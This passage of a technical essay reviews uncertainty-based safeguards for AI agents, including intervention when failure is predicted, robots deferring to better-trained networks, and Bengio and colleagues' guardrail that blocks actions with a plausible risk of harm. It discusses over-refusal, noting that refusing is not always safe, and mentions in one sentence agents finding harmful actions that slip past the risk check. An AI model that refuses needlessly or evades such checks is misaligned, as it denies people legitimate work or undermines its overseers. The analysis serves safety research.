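Interrupting an agent can also do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that predicted an agent's failures well (AUC 0.94). When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On one set of questions, every version of this intervention lowered one agent's success rate by at least 25 percentage points, because the agent often failed tasks it would have completed without the interruption.

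They give a formula for when interrupting pays. If the agent fails on a share p of tasks, intervention rescues a share r of those failures and spoils a share d of the successes, the success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive when p exceeds d/(r + d). In a pilot with 50 household tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed on 89%, and on the full set of 202 tasks the clearest improvement was 2.8 points. An output temperature fitted on question answering suppressed too many useful interventions on these household tasks. This is output scaling and not posterior tempering, but it is the same mistake as choosing T on familiar data.

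Robotics provides the closest comparison to deferring to a better-informed human. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) studied a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, they handed its most uncertain starting situations to a similar network with broader training, which succeeded about 80% of the time. The first network succeeded 24% of the time initially and about half the time after further training.

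They compared disagreement between two separately trained networks with a score from a single network. The single-network score is the variance of a Gaussian process fitted to the network's internal representations of its training examples, so it rises as a situation becomes less like them. Keller and colleagues tried it on two parts of the network, the one that interprets the images and the instruction and the one that generates the movements. In the table, 0 means no better than random referral and 1 means a perfect choice:

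| Score | All tasks together | Within one task | Minutes to score 500 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two networks | 0.48 | 0.07 | 38.8 |
| Gaussian process, image and language part | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Gaussian process, movement part | 0.51 | 0.11 | 8.9 |
| Number of training examples for the task | 0.52 | – | – |

Counting training examples did as well as any uncertainty score, because what mattered most was which tasks the robot had practised. Within a task, none of the scores was a good basis for choosing. Chance explains much of this failure, since after further training 44% of the variation in success was between repeats of the same situation. Even a ranking based on one observed attempt by each network reached only 0.27.

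### Refusing because one plausible hypothesis predicts harm

When no human is available to take over, a system can't defer and must either act or refuse. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose blocking an action if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the world gives it a high probability of harm. They compare the hypotheses to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the experts' opinions would be dangerous if the one who is right is in the minority. Always following the most worried expert would be safe, but it would let that expert block an action even when the evidence has almost ruled out their view.

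Their main rule ranks hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. It blocks an action if the probability of harm under any kept hypothesis exceeds a set limit. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule never drops the true hypothesis, so the highest harm probability among the kept hypotheses is never below the true one. Unlike a conformal guarantee, this one does not require exchangeable data.

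A second rule picks the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability, and uses that hypothesis's estimate of harm. This rule is simpler, but its guarantee requires independent data from a fixed source and holds only after an unknown number of observations.

Cooling undermines both rules. Suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and give a proposed action harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.8. At T = 0.5, the posterior probabilities are squared and rescaled, which makes them about 0.990, 0.010 and 0.0001. With α = 0.005 and a harm limit of 0.05, the results are:

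| Estimate of harm | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.011, allow | 0.0013, allow |
| Hypothesis with the largest product | 0.8, block | 0.001, allow |
| Most worried hypothesis on the list | 0.8, block | 0.02, allow |

The averaged estimate allows the action at both temperatures, so a system that uses only the average would miss the warning in both cases. The two cautious rules respond to the warning at T = 1 but miss it when the posterior is cooled.

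With a complete list of hypotheses, the designer could restore the warning by lowering α to 0.0001. This would be harder for a system that works from samples, because 100 draws would include the dissenting hypothesis with a probability of 63% at T = 1 but only about 1% at T = 0.5.

The guarantee also depends on T. Its proof relies on the fact that the odds of a rival hypothesis against the true one do not grow on average. Suppose a coin is fair and the rival hypothesis says that it lands heads 80% of the time. Heads multiplies the rival's odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and tails by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which average 1. At T = 0.5 the factors become 2.56 and 0.16, which average 1.36. Starting from even odds, five heads in a row leave the true hypothesis with a probability of 8.7% at T = 1 but only 0.9% at T = 0.5. With α = 0.02, it would stay on the list at T = 1 but drop off at T = 0.5.

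If cooling corrects a known mistake, such as treating five doctors who agree as one doctor, the colder posterior is correct, including the lower probability it gives the dissenting hypothesis. A designer who cooled the posterior only to improve test scores has no such justification for ignoring the warning.

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a small game with ten possible actions and 1,024 hypotheses about the rewards. A reward above a threshold counted as an explosion and ended the game. The guardrail blocked almost everything when α was near 0, which kept both explosions and reward low, but it rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. At α = 1 the list contains only the most probable hypothesis, which is also where a posterior concentrates as T goes to zero. With middle values of α, the rule did about as well as averaging over the posterior, sometimes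 better and sometimes worse.

The guarantee does not carry over directly from this game to a neural network. The proofs assume a countable set of hypotheses and a prior that gives positive probability to the true one, but a Gaussian prior over weights gives zero probability to every individual weight setting. Bengio and colleagues list other open problems, including how to limit excessive caution, how to approximate the posterior for large models, and how to stop an agent from finding harmful actions that wrongly pass the risk check.

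They also assumed that refusing is safe, since their game ended if the guardrail rejected every action. Zhang and colleagues similarly gave quitting a value of zero. A retina patient who waits a week for a doctor is usually in little more danger than before. But if a car has a 2% chance of a collision when it drives on and a 5% chance when it stops in its lane, stopping is the worse choice, however uncertain the car's software is. The rule has to compare the harm of acting with the harm of not acting, since a plausible hypothesis can predict harm from either.

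### How much should depend on the posterior

The strongest claim for Bayesian uncertainty is that it could be a system's only safeguard. This might be reasonable in a narrow setting, such as a clinic that uses one type of camera, regularly checks the system on labelled photographs, and has a doctor with time to spare and patients who can wait. Such a clinic could test all four premises, but most of its assurance would come from the risk bound and the regular checks, which would work equally well with a non-Bayesian score. For an agent that meets new situations and can take irreversible actions, nobody has shown that all four premises hold at once. Hypothesis-based blocking is the most serious attempt to provide a guarantee for such agents, but it needs a better posterior than anyone can now compute for a large network.

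A more modest position is to treat the posterior as one safeguard among several. Lin and colleagues describe capability gating, which withholds certain kinds of action in advance, regardless of how confident the system is. For example, an agent could read files freely but need a person's approval to delete any. This limits the damage when the agent is wrong but its uncertainty score is low. It also helps when the score is accurate but the system doesn't act on it. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Yeke and colleagues in which robots carried on despite signs of uncertainty.

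Adding a safeguard helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. If a network makes 40 errors and its uncertainty score catches 75% of them, ten get through. A second check that catches 60% of those would leave four, but one based on a similar score might catch none. A detector for unusual photographs, or a doctor who reviews a random sample, therefore complements the posterior better than another confidence score from the same network.

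A third view is that posteriors are not worth using when deep ensembles are available. In the retina tests, a deep ensemble of three networks caught a slightly larger share of its own errors on American photographs than a single mean-field network did, and it needed three passes per photograph instead of five. But on Indian photographs the mean-field network caught the slightly larger share, so a clinic expecting a similar shift could reasonably prefer the posterior.

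A Bayesian method can also be preferable because it needs less training. An ensemble of three needs three training runs, which few organisations can afford for the largest models, whereas a Laplace approximation can use a network that already exists. But the robot experiments suggest that a Gaussian process fitted to one network's representations may be a better choice. It did about as well as a two-network ensemble in a fiftieth of the time, and it needs no posterior over the network's weights and no posterior temperature.
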